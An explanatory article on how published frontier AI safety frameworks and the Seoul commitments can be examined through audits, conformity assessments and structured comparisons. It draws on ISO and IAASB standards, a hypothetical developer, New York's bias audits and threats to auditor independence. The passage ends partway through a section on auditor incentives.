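# Audits, conformity assessments and comparisons of published AI safety commitments: what separates them

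## Published AI safety commitments and three ways to examine them

A published safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer explains how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons or attacking computer networks. It consists largely of commitments to do or not do certain things. Outsiders can draw on three kinds of examination to judge these commitments. In an audit, an auditor gathers evidence and compares it with criteria set beforehand. In a conformity assessment, someone, possibly the developer itself, demonstrates that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. In a structured comparison, researchers read several companies' published documents with the same set of questions and sort or score the answers. The three use different evidence, so a good result in one does not guarantee a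 good result in another.

### What the frameworks contain

The idea goes back to METR, a non-profit that studies the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements that recur in the twelve frameworks public in December 2025. The frameworks centre on a conditional promise. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. It then tests its models against the threshold and states what it will do once a model reaches it. OpenAI, for example, has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At its higher "Critical"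 threshold, safeguards must be in place during development.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities at which a model would need new protections | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the model's parameters against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
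| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Fewer of the twelve frameworks include promises to stop than promises to protect, and five don't cover drawing out a model's full abilities in testing. The counts also show only whether a passage is present, and its wording may be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development. Such wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

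### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, as it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Anthropic had published the first framework that September. The practice spread when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the large American developers alongside firms such as Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

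The agreed text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out voluntary commitments in eight numbered paragraphs. The companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep a risk below its threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. They agreed to publish a safety framework showing how they were meeting the commitments by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

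NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. The organisers' programme included no follow-up on the promise to publish, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI.

Twelve of the twenty have nevertheless published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these documents, names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR counts neither among the twelve. In November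 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled within the year.

The figure of twelve dates from December 2025, and later evidence on the best-known developers is consistent with it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's review of nine companies, uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks by then, while Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none. The institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. The number of companies does not quite match the number of documents, since Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025 beside its older policy.

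Publication is no longer voluntary for some developers. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but say it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which they supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

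The texts also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and eight earlier versions, four of them from February to May 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as a model nears a danger threshold. Anyone examining a commitment therefore first has to specify its version and date.

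### Developer A

Checking whether a company keeps its published commitments is harder than finding out what they are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance with frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group of researchers, calls for coordinated verification so that others can check, compare and track commitments and their implementation.

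In a hypothetical case, Developer A promises in its framework to test every model for cyber capabilities (how well the model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems) before release, and to publish the results within 30 days of release. It releases five models and publishes all five sets of results on time. But according to its internal logs, it tested one of the models four days after release.

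Anyone can check whether Developer A published its test results on time, because the release and publication dates are public. Checking whether it tested every model before release, the other half of its promise, requires the company's logs. Developer A might print a test date in its published results, but readers would have only the company's word for it. The public dates show that Developer A met its publication deadline for all five models, but the logs show that it tested only four of them before release, so it broke the testing half of its promise.

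Some breaches are visible from public information. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues could point this out without access to the company.

It also matters who does the examining, and people who work with standards classify examiners by their relation to the thing examined. Developer A's compliance staff are a first party when they go through the logs, because they belong to the organisation that provides the models. A hospital that sends a security specialist to look at the test records before it signs a contract to run one of the models is a second party, because it has a user's interest in the answer. A firm that is independent of Developer A and has no such interest is a third party. These labels don't indicate how skilled examiners are or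 how much they can see. The compliance staff can open the logs whenever they like, whereas the independent firm normally needs Developer A's permission. A researcher with no ties to the company who only compares publication dates is also a third party, but she would never learn of the late test.

### Four questions about one promise

Suppose a newspaper reports that Developer A "lives up to its safety framework". This claim could answer any of four questions, and each requires its own evidence.

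The first way to examine a commitment is to establish what the developer has promised, which requires only a careful reading of the document. Developer A has promised to test every model for one kind of capability before release, with a deadline for the results. It has made no promise about what happens if a model turns out to be dangerous.

That gap affects adequacy, which is whether the promised measure, fully carried out, would be enough for the risk. Developer A could discover that a model can break into hospital networks, release it the same afternoon, publish the results four weeks later and still keep its promise as written. Real frameworks raise the same problem in less obvious ways. A developer might set a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which records whether a commitment is present,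 cannot detect this.

Adherence means that the company does what it promised, and the logs show whether it does. Written commitments are a poor guide to adherence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies, which found that fulfilment varied across measures.

The last question is effectiveness, or whether the measure works. Developer A could run five tests on time and still miss the danger if the tests are too easy or its testers lack the skill to bring out what the model can do. Safeguards can also fail after a company has installed them as promised. In tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Effectiveness is close to adequacy, but the two differ mainly in the evidence they require. An examiner can judge adequacy from the plan and the risk before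 the first test, but needs results to judge effectiveness. A year without an incident is weak evidence of effectiveness, since Developer A may have been lucky.

The Seoul text already separates some of these questions. In paragraph VIII, the companies commit to explaining how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing both the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. Paragraph I adds the efficacy of the mitigations a company has put in place.

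### What each examination asks

Structured comparisons examine how different developers' published documents differ, so they deal mostly with content. Stelling and colleagues assessed each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and excluded model cards and internal practice. They rate firm wording above discretionary wording, so Developer A's unconditional promise about every model would score higher than a rival's promise to test "where appropriate", and Developer A's late test would not affect the result. Other comparisons are broader. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index grade frameworks in one part and the risk assessments that companies have carried out in another. For the risk assessments, they use public material and the companies' answers to a survey, which lets them examine adherence only as far as those sources cover it.

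A conformity assessment checks whether something fulfils specified requirements. If it does, the assessor can issue a statement saying so, which standards bodies call an attestation. The requirements have to exist first, and may come from a law, a standard or a promise that someone has made precise enough to check. For Developer A, the requirement could be that every released model has a test record dated before its release. Four models would pass, but the fifth has no such record, so nobody could honestly issue the statement for all five. Developer A could carry out the assessment itself, using its own staff and logs, and it would still be a conformity assessment.

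An auditor assesses how far the evidence shows that a company has met criteria set beforehand, and documents the process (the formal definition adds further conditions). With Developer A's promise as the criteria, the auditor would collect the release dates, the publication dates and the logs, check that nobody has altered the logs, and report that the company published on time for all five models and tested in time for four. If Developer A shows her only the published results, she can report on the publication but can't reach a conclusion about the testing. Her finding concerns adherence to the company's own promise, so the audit has the same gaps as the promise. She would have no ground for objecting if Developer A released a model that had failed its test.

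## What makes an examination an audit

The auditor who checked Developer A's logs used criteria that already existed, gathered evidence and documented what she did. Standards bodies and accountants have each defined this kind of work. Their definitions agree on the basics but differ on other points, including whether the auditor must be independent.

### Three definitions

The broadest definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under this definition, an auditor obtains relevant information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, a service, a process or a management system, which is the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to reach its objectives.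 A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether general or detailed. According to a note in the vocabulary, the requirements must exist before the audit so that the auditor knows what information to obtain. An audit can be one step in a conformity assessment.

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current edition of ISO 19011, gives a stricter definition. An audit must be systematic, independent and documented, and the auditor needs objective evidence, meaning data that support the existence or truth of something. An engineer's remark that the team always tests first may be relevant, but the auditor can't use it as audit evidence unless she can verify it. ISO's independence requirement still allows internal audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, so Developer A's compliance staff could audit its testing team.

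The accountants' standard is *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), better known as ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). As its title suggests, accountants use "audit" for work on financial statements and call a similar check on other matters an "assurance engagement". An accountant who examined Developer A's test records under ISAE 3000 would be carrying out an audit in ISO's sense but would not call it one.

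An assurance engagement involves a practitioner, who does the examining; a party responsible for the subject matter; and the intended users of the report, who are people other than the responsible party. For Developer A, these could be an accounting firm, the company itself and the hospital that is thinking of running one of its models. The practitioner needs an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria that the users can see, and enough evidence of adequate quality. She must put her conclusion in a written report. If one of these preconditions is missing and nobody can supply it, she must decline the engagement unless the law obliges her to accept it, in which case she may not claim to have followed ISAE 3000.

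| Element | ISO/IEC | ISO | IAASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Specified requirements | Audit criteria | Suitable criteria, open to the users |
| Evidence | Relevant information | Objective evidence | Sufficient and appropriate evidence |
| Objective evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Not in the definition | Yes, but internal audits qualify | Yes |
| Documentation | Not in the definition | Yes | Yes |
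| Written report | Not in the definition | A step in the procedure | Yes |
| Separate users | No | No | Yes |

All three definitions require criteria, evidence and an objective comparison between them. A researcher who attacks a model to see how it fails has evidence but no criteria, so her work is not an audit under any of them, though it may be useful. ISO/IEC's definition is so broad that it might cover some structured comparisons. The comparison by Stelling and colleagues, for example, comes close to an audit of twelve documents. Its evidence came only from those texts, so it was not an audit of twelve companies.

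In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for an examination of an AI system's outcomes, mainly after deployment, and associate it with finding fault. They use "assurance" for a broader examination that also covers the system's design and development, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. By their definition, checking whether Developer A tested its models in time would not be an audit because it concerns process, whereas ISO/IEC lists processes among the things one can audit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both kinds of work. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement that it has "passed an audit" until they know what the auditor examined and against which criteria.

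### Auditing Developer A step by step

ISO's audit procedure runs from the first contact with the organisation to a follow-up after the report. For Developer A, the auditor first sets the scope, which fixes the activities, places and period she will examine. She chooses the testing promise in the current version of the framework and the models the company released during the past year. Developer A gives her a list of five models. The company may have left out a model it offered only to a few customers, so she checks the list against its release notes, price lists and contracts. She finds no sixth model.

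Next come the criteria. The promise of a cyber test before release and results within 30 days sounds precise, but "release" could mean the day of the public launch or the day on which the first outside customer could use the model. If customers had early access, the choice could decide whether a test was late. An updated version might or might not count as a new model, and a test might count from the day it starts or the day it ends. The auditor settles these points with the company before she looks at any dates. They agree that a release happens when anyone outside the company can first use the model, and that a test counts once it is complete. If *r* is the release date, *t* the date on which the test ended and *p* the date of publication, every model must satisfy two conditions:

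*t* < *r* and *p* ≤ *r* + 30 days

The evidence plan lists the source for each date. Archived copies of the company's website show *p*, and server records of the first outside request show *r*. For *t*, the auditor needs the internal test logs. Developer A keeps these itself, so she also asks for the records of its computing use, where a large test leaves traces. If the log shows a test on 3 March but the computing records show the machines idle until 11 March, ISAE 3000 requires her to work out what further checks are necessary and consider how the conflict affects the rest of her work.

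She then decides how many models to examine. According to the 2018 edition of ISO's guidelines, auditors generally work from samples because they have limited time and resources, and the sampling affects how much confidence their conclusions deserve. If she checked only three of Developer A's five models, chosen at random, four of the ten possible samples would leave out the model with the late test, so she would have a 40 per cent chance of missing it. If a company had released 100 models and tested five of them late, even a random sample of 20 would miss all five about 32 per cent of the time. A clean sample therefore can't prove that a company kept a promise about every model, although a single late test is enough to show that it didn't. Because Developer A has only five models, the auditor checks them all.

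She compares the evidence with the criteria and reaches ten findings, two for each model. All five publication dates and four of the five test dates conform. The fifth test date, *t* = *r* + 4 days, is a nonconformity. ISO uses "compliance" and "non-compliance" only for findings against legal or regulatory requirements, so an auditor who follows its usage would call this late test "non-compliance" only if a law obliged Developer A to keep its promise.

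The auditor bases her conclusion on all the findings and the purpose of the audit. She concludes that the company kept its publication promise and broke its testing promise. Concluding only "nine out of ten" would be accurate but misleading, because the promise covered every model. She may add that the lapse lasted four days and affected one model, which helps readers judge how serious it was. During those four days, however, outsiders were using a model whose cyber capabilities the company had not tested.

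In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that the auditor state in her final report what she examined, what she left out and why, the level of assurance, her conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind them and her recommendations. Under their proposal, the company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records its objections. The company's board receives the full report, while the public may get a summary, along with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. Without that confirmation, Developer A could publish a summary that includes the five good findings on publication and omits the late test. In a follow-up, the auditor could check whether Developer A now blocks a release until a completed test record exists.

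### How much confidence the conclusion gives

The IAASB distinguishes two levels of assurance that a practitioner can give about a statement. For reasonable assurance, she reduces the risk of clearing a false statement to an acceptably low level, then gives her opinion. For limited assurance, she does less work and accepts a higher risk. She reports only whether anything has come to her attention that makes her believe the statement is materially wrong, meaning wrong in a way that matters to readers. Limited assurance must still raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

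Suppose Developer A states that it tested all five models before release. A practitioner who believed this could write one of two sentences, depending on the level:

- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, Developer A's statement is correct in all material respects."
- Limited assurance: "Based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Developer A's statement is materially wrong."

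The limited version depends as much on how thoroughly the practitioner searched as on what the company did. She might only read Developer A's release checklist, interview the head of testing and compare the test dates in the checklist with the release dates. If staff had entered the planned test dates instead of the actual ones, the late test would appear to have been on time, and she could honestly report that she had found no problems.

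For reasonable assurance, she would also have to understand the company's internal controls over the statement, such as any rule that someone must check the dates against the logs. She would evaluate the design of those controls and confirm that they exist, which takes more than asking the staff responsible. To rely on them, she would need evidence that they work. This would probably lead her to the logs and the late test. A practitioner giving limited assurance must also pursue problems, but only once she notices one. If a date looks odd, she has to keep investigating until she can either conclude that it probably doesn't make the statement materially wrong or establish that it does.

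A practitioner can give reasonable assurance on a company's statement even if the company broke its promise. In what IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone else measures the subject matter and the practitioner checks the result. ("Attestation" has a different meaning in conformity assessment.) If Developer A changed its statement to "we tested four of our five models before release", the practitioner could give the statement a clean opinion, because it is true. A newspaper could then report that accountants had found no errors in Developer A's safety statement, and readers might never learn that the company had promised to test all five. To avoid this, the practitioner can word her conclusion in terms of the testing and the promise, which ISAE 3000 also allows. She can also avoid it through a direct engagement, in which she measures the testing against the promise herself.

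### Turning a vague commitment into a criterion

Developer A's promise needed a few definitions before anyone could audit it. A commitment such as "we may consider pausing where appropriate" would need far more work, and Stelling and colleagues found discretionary wording of this kind in most frameworks.

The sentence about pausing could count as a requirement under ISO/IEC's definition, since specified requirements can be general. IAASB is stricter and lists five qualities that make criteria suitable. The accountancy body ICAEW explains each quality, and the sentence is hard to reconcile with any of them.

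| Quality | What it means | Problem with "we may consider pausing where appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criteria lead to conclusions that help users make decisions | A customer wants to know whether the company will stop, and learns only whether it thought about stopping |
| Completeness | They leave out no factor that could affect the conclusion | The sentence has no trigger, deadline or decision-maker, and doesn't define a pause |
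| Reliability | Similarly qualified practitioners reach reasonably consistent results | Two auditors could disagree about when a pause is appropriate |
| Neutrality | They lead to conclusions free from bias | The company decides what is appropriate, so it can always justify its choice |
| Understandability | They lead to clear conclusions | Readers may mistake the sentence for a promise to pause |

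The wording also makes a breach impossible. A company complies whether or not it ever considers a pause, so an auditor could read every email and meeting record without finding a nonconformity. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who sees this at the start should ask for better criteria and normally decline the work if she can't get them. If she notices only after accepting the work, she has to consider withdrawing. If she stays, she has to qualify her conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one.

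Developer A could turn the sentence into something an auditor can check:

> If a model solves 40 per cent or more of the tasks in the cyber test described in the annex, we will stop training it within 48 hours. We will not resume training or release the model until our safety board has confirmed in writing that, with safeguards in place, it solves fewer than 10 per cent. We will publish the date of every pause within 30 days.

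An auditor can now ask for the test scores, the training records, the board's confirmation and the publication date. If a model scored 46 per cent at noon on 3 May and training was still running on 6 May, the company broke its commitment. Two competent auditors with the same records should agree about that.

The new text also commits Developer A to far more than the old one did, so the auditor can't write it for the company and then report that the company broke it. If Developer A wants to keep its discretion, it could adopt a narrower commitment that its safety board will meet within seven days of any model reaching 40 per cent, decide whether to pause and record its reasons. That commitment is just as easy to audit, but it guarantees only a meeting and a written decision, so the board could comply while voting against a pause every time.

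A precise commitment can still be inadequate. A model that solves 35 per cent of the tasks may already be dangerous, and the company may expect its models to do badly on the test in the annex. If so, the new wording still has a problem with neutrality, even though its numbers are exact.

### Who sets the criteria

That possibility is one reason some researchers don't want companies to control the standard they are judged by. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to choose their methods, define metrics and set the criteria for success or failure, rather than just validate an approach the company has already selected. They also want auditors to be able to adjust the scope during an audit, because important problems may emerge only once the work is under way. Otherwise, a company that negotiates a narrow scope could formally honour its commitments while leaving serious risks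 unexamined.

This seems to contradict ISO/IEC's note that the requirements come first. There are good reasons for the note besides the one ISO/IEC gives. Suppose an auditor tests a model's safeguards, sees that 12 per cent of attacks succeed and only then chooses a pass mark. The company would pass if the auditor allowed 15 per cent and fail if the auditor allowed only 10, so the auditor's sympathies could determine the outcome. The company also could not have prepared to meet a standard it had not been told about. In the same report, Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and call for predefined criteria in every audit, drawn from regulation, international standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. They also concede that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for frontier AI exists yet.

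Separating the criterion from the method of measurement removes much of the conflict between fixed requirements and an auditor's freedom to choose her methods. In Developer A's case, the criterion is that a test ends before release. The auditor can establish the date from logs, computing records or interviews, and she can change her method halfway through without changing the criterion. If she distrusts the logs and turns to the computing records, Developer A still has to meet the same condition.

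The separation works less well for commitments that contain no numbers. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. An auditor could measure the safeguards by having skilled attackers try to get past them, but she would have to decide how many attempts each attacker gets. If each attempt had an independent 7 per cent chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor would also have to decide which result counts as "sufficient". Together, these two choices determine whether the company passes, even though the number of attempts looks like a detail of method. By making them, the auditor decides much of what the promise requires.

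An auditor can still set her own metrics and pass mark if she records them before she begins the tests. ISO/IEC's note covers when the requirements must exist but leaves open who writes them, which is the main concern of the complaint about pre-selected approaches. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the criteria in advance, which scientists call pre-registration, because it prevents auditors from fitting their standard to the results. ISAE 3000 also requires that the intended users be able to see the criteria, so they can judge whether the pass mark was reasonable.

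If the auditor supplies the pass mark, a failure shows that the company fell short of the auditor's reading of its promise, and the company may fairly reply that it never agreed to that mark. The auditor therefore has to state in the report which criteria came from the company and which from her. Freedom to adjust the scope creates another difficulty. An auditor who comes across an unexpected danger shouldn't ignore it, but she has no prior criterion for judging it. She could report what she saw as an observation without a verdict, then agree on new criteria and examine it separately. ISAE 3000 offers a partial model. It lets a practitioner agree to change the terms of an engagement if there is a reasonable justification, but she may not disregard evidence she obtained before the change, so a company can't remove an awkward finding by narrowing the scope afterwards.

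### New York's bias audits

An examination can lack a pass mark even if it has a fixed method, an independent examiner and a published result. New York City's Local Law 144 created such an examination for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use the software only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Researchers have since built an audit procedure around the law, which Kim and colleagues cite as one of the few frameworks that guide an AI audit from start to finish.

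The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor first works out the selection rate of each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. She then divides each rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool screens applications for a job with these invented results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
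|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 250 | 100 | 40% | 40 ÷ 40 = 1.00 |
| Women | 180 | 54 | 30% | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |

Women in this example are three-quarters as likely as men to get through. The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The city's rules specify how to compute the ratios but set no ratio at which a tool fails. An employer has fulfilled the duty to obtain a bias audit whether its tool scores 0.75 for women or 0.30, though in either case it might still face a claim under the laws against discrimination.

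Calculating the impact ratio is closer to a test than an audit in ISO/IEC's vocabulary. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure, and the impact ratio is one such characteristic. An audit must determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements, and the rules set no requirement for the size of the ratio. An independent auditor makes the ratio more trustworthy, but there is still no requirement to judge it against.

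The requirements in Local Law 144, for instance that the bias audit be less than a year old and that the employer publish a summary, apply to the employer's conduct. An inspector who checked whether each employer using hiring software had a recent bias audit on its website would be auditing the employers, and would have clear grounds for a finding against any that did not. The person who calculates the impact ratios examines the tool, for which there is no such standard. If the city required every impact ratio to be at least 0.80, the same calculation would support a finding that the tool in the example does not meet the requirement.

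The calculation is useful even without a pass mark, because applicants, journalists and regulators can compare the published ratios and apply their own standards. But the existence of a bias audit doesn't show that the tool did well in it. The same is true when an AI developer publishes the results of an outside "safety audit" in which the examiners measured how often a model helped with cyberattacks but hadn't set in advance how often would be too often.

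### How research on AI audits measures up

Researchers also use the word loosely. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed papers on system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and how the system fits into its surroundings. An auditor might look at how doctors use a diagnostic tool's recommendations to decide which patients to see first, rather than measuring only the underlying model's accuracy. They screened 4,259 documents, most of them from searches of six databases in November 2024, and kept 58. They deliberately did not impose a definition of "audit" when selecting papers, so their collection reflects how authors in the field use the word.

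They then compared the collection with three conditions that apply to audits in established industries such as aerospace:

- The auditors are independent and external.
- They follow a systematic, traceable process in accordance with a standard or certification framework.
- They gather evidence at the level of the possible fault, so that a fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system.

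Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Nearly three-quarters were internal, and in 46.6 per cent the system's developers helped examine it. More than half of the papers did not use the term "auditor". Many described joint work by people such as developers, medical experts and users, without making clear who led it or was responsible for the result.

The papers did no better on standards. Many proposed their own requirements or reporting formats, but fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification. That is at most two of the 58 papers, so no more than two could meet all three conditions. Together, the papers contained more than 28 approaches and assessed 33 qualities, from robustness to trust, so the results of one audit would be hard to compare with those of another.

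Davis and colleagues consider the condition about the level of evidence "readily met" because they selected only papers that look beyond the model. This is probably too generous, because although their selection ensured that each paper dealt with a system, they also report that many papers treated measurements of a model as if they described the whole system. One claimed to audit systems that classify skin cancer but measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of actual cancers it detects). A hospital could install a highly sensitive model and still miss cancers if the software attached the results to the wrong patients.

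One reason not to judge these papers too harshly is that nearly two-thirds of them propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one, so the absence of an outside auditor is less surprising than in a report on a finished audit. The reviewers also searched mainly academic databases, left out ISO standards, and acknowledge that they may have missed work from industry and community groups. Their condition on auditors is stricter than ISO's definition, which allows an internal examination to be an audit. Some of the internal audits in the collection might qualify under ISO's definition if the people who carried them out were independent of the work they examined.

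Still, the reviewers conclude that the work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing, and they suspect that it relies on insiders largely because they have easier access. An examiner studying how a system's parts interact may need data, model parameters and technical records that several companies hold. Developers and managers already have some of this material, while an outsider has to ask for it.

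## What independence requires

Insiders can get access to the logs more easily than outsiders, but readers may suspect them of going easy on their employer. An inside examiner might do so because the company can overrule her, or because she wants a particular result, even if nobody can overrule her.

### Control and bias

The 2020 edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary introduced its definitions of independence and impartiality. Independence is the freedom of a person or organisation from the control or authority of another. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome of an examination, and a note explains objectivity as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest.

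An examiner can be impartial or independent without being both. Suppose a member of Developer A's compliance staff finds the late test and reports it exactly as the logs show it, although the head of testing has asked her to call it a clerical error. She is impartial, but she isn't independent of the company, which could still withhold her report. An outside firm that takes no orders from Developer A is independent in ISO/IEC's sense, but its impartiality is doubtful if it hopes to win a large consulting contract from the company next year.

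An examiner's independence is easier to check than her impartiality. Contracts and organisation charts show who can dismiss her, edit her report or stop its publication. Nobody can inspect her motives in the same way, so rules for auditors mostly forbid circumstances that tend to produce bias, such as a financial interest in the client.

Under ISO/IEC's rule, an examination by an outside body is still first-party work if the body acts on the company's behalf and under its control. The vocabulary's example is a consultant who carries out internal audits. Suppose Developer A hires a consultant, chooses the three models she may look at and keeps the right to rewrite her report. Her work is first-party, and a press release about a "review by an outside expert" would mislead readers. If her contract instead let her choose the records and publish her findings, her work could be third-party.

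Payment alone doesn't make an examination first-party, because the rule depends on whom the examiner acts for and who controls her. But the vocabulary doesn't specify how much influence amounts to control. A client that can't edit a report may still be able to delay it for six months, or hire someone else after an unfavorable one.

An internal auditor can't be independent of her employer, which has authority over her, but she can be independent of the people whose work she examines. If Developer A's auditor reports to the head of testing, she has to tell her own boss that his team tested a model late. If she reports to a board committee instead, and the head of testing has no say over her pay or tasks, she is independent of him. Such an audit can give the board reliable information, but outsiders have to trust the board not to withhold it. Many developers don't promise this kind of audit.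 Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for the role of internal audit in their frameworks.

### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

The international code of ethics for accountants names five kinds of threat to an auditor's objectivity. All of them could arise at Developer A.

| Threat | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor stands to gain or lose from the result | Developer A provides half of an audit firm's income |
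| Self-review | The auditor judges her own earlier work | A firm designs Developer A's cyber test and later audits whether the test is sound |
| Advocacy | The auditor has promoted the client's position | An auditor has told legislators that Developer A's framework makes new laws unnecessary |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too trusting | An auditor accepts a former colleague's explanation of a strange date without checking it |
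| Intimidation | Pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | Developer A threatens to cut off an auditor's access to its models if she reports the late test |

AI developers can put pressure on auditors through access as well as fees. A research group that audits a developer may also need that company's models for its own studies, and an investigation can use a great deal of computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, cites METR's investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's models took part. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI credits, which OpenAI provided free. This isn't evidence that OpenAI influenced the findings, but an auditor that depends on such help could struggle to continue if the company withdrew it.

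The comparison of twelve companies by Stelling and colleagues is a case of self-review. They carried it out at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, and disclosed in two footnotes that SaferAI had contributed to the process of writing G42's framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

SaferAI's involvement could have raised G42's score in two ways. The scorers may have been generous towards passages that their own organisation had helped to write. Alternatively, they may have scored the framework correctly, and it did well because SaferAI had steered G42 towards what it looks for. That would break no rules, but G42 would have had help from people who knew the scoring criteria, which come from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the comparison.

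Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning and the relevant quotations for every score, so a sceptical reader can rescore G42's framework. Two researchers also reviewed all the scores after the first round, but this review took place among the co-authors, so it doesn't remove the self-review threat. An outside group could provide a stronger check by scoring the framework without first seeing SaferAI's scores. The conflict has little effect on the overall finding that frameworks score poorly, since the median stays at 18 per cent without G42.

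### What happened when auditors had a reason to be accurate

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers allow for it, but doesn't change the auditor's incentives. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used a two-year randomised experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when those incentives change. Plants there used private third-party auditors, but chose and paid the auditors themselves.

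The researchers found that this system was "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. If the limit for a pollutant were 150 units, for example, an auditor might report 140 for a chimney that emitted 220. Honest measurements would be unlikely to cluster just under a limit, so the pattern suggests that auditors knew what result their clients needed and reported it.

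The researchers restructured the audit market for the plants in the treatment group to give auditors an incentive to report accurately. The aim in any such market is to make an auditor's income depend less on the client's satisfaction. A regulator might choose the auditor, pay her from a fund the client doesn't control, or send a second team to repeat some of her measurements.

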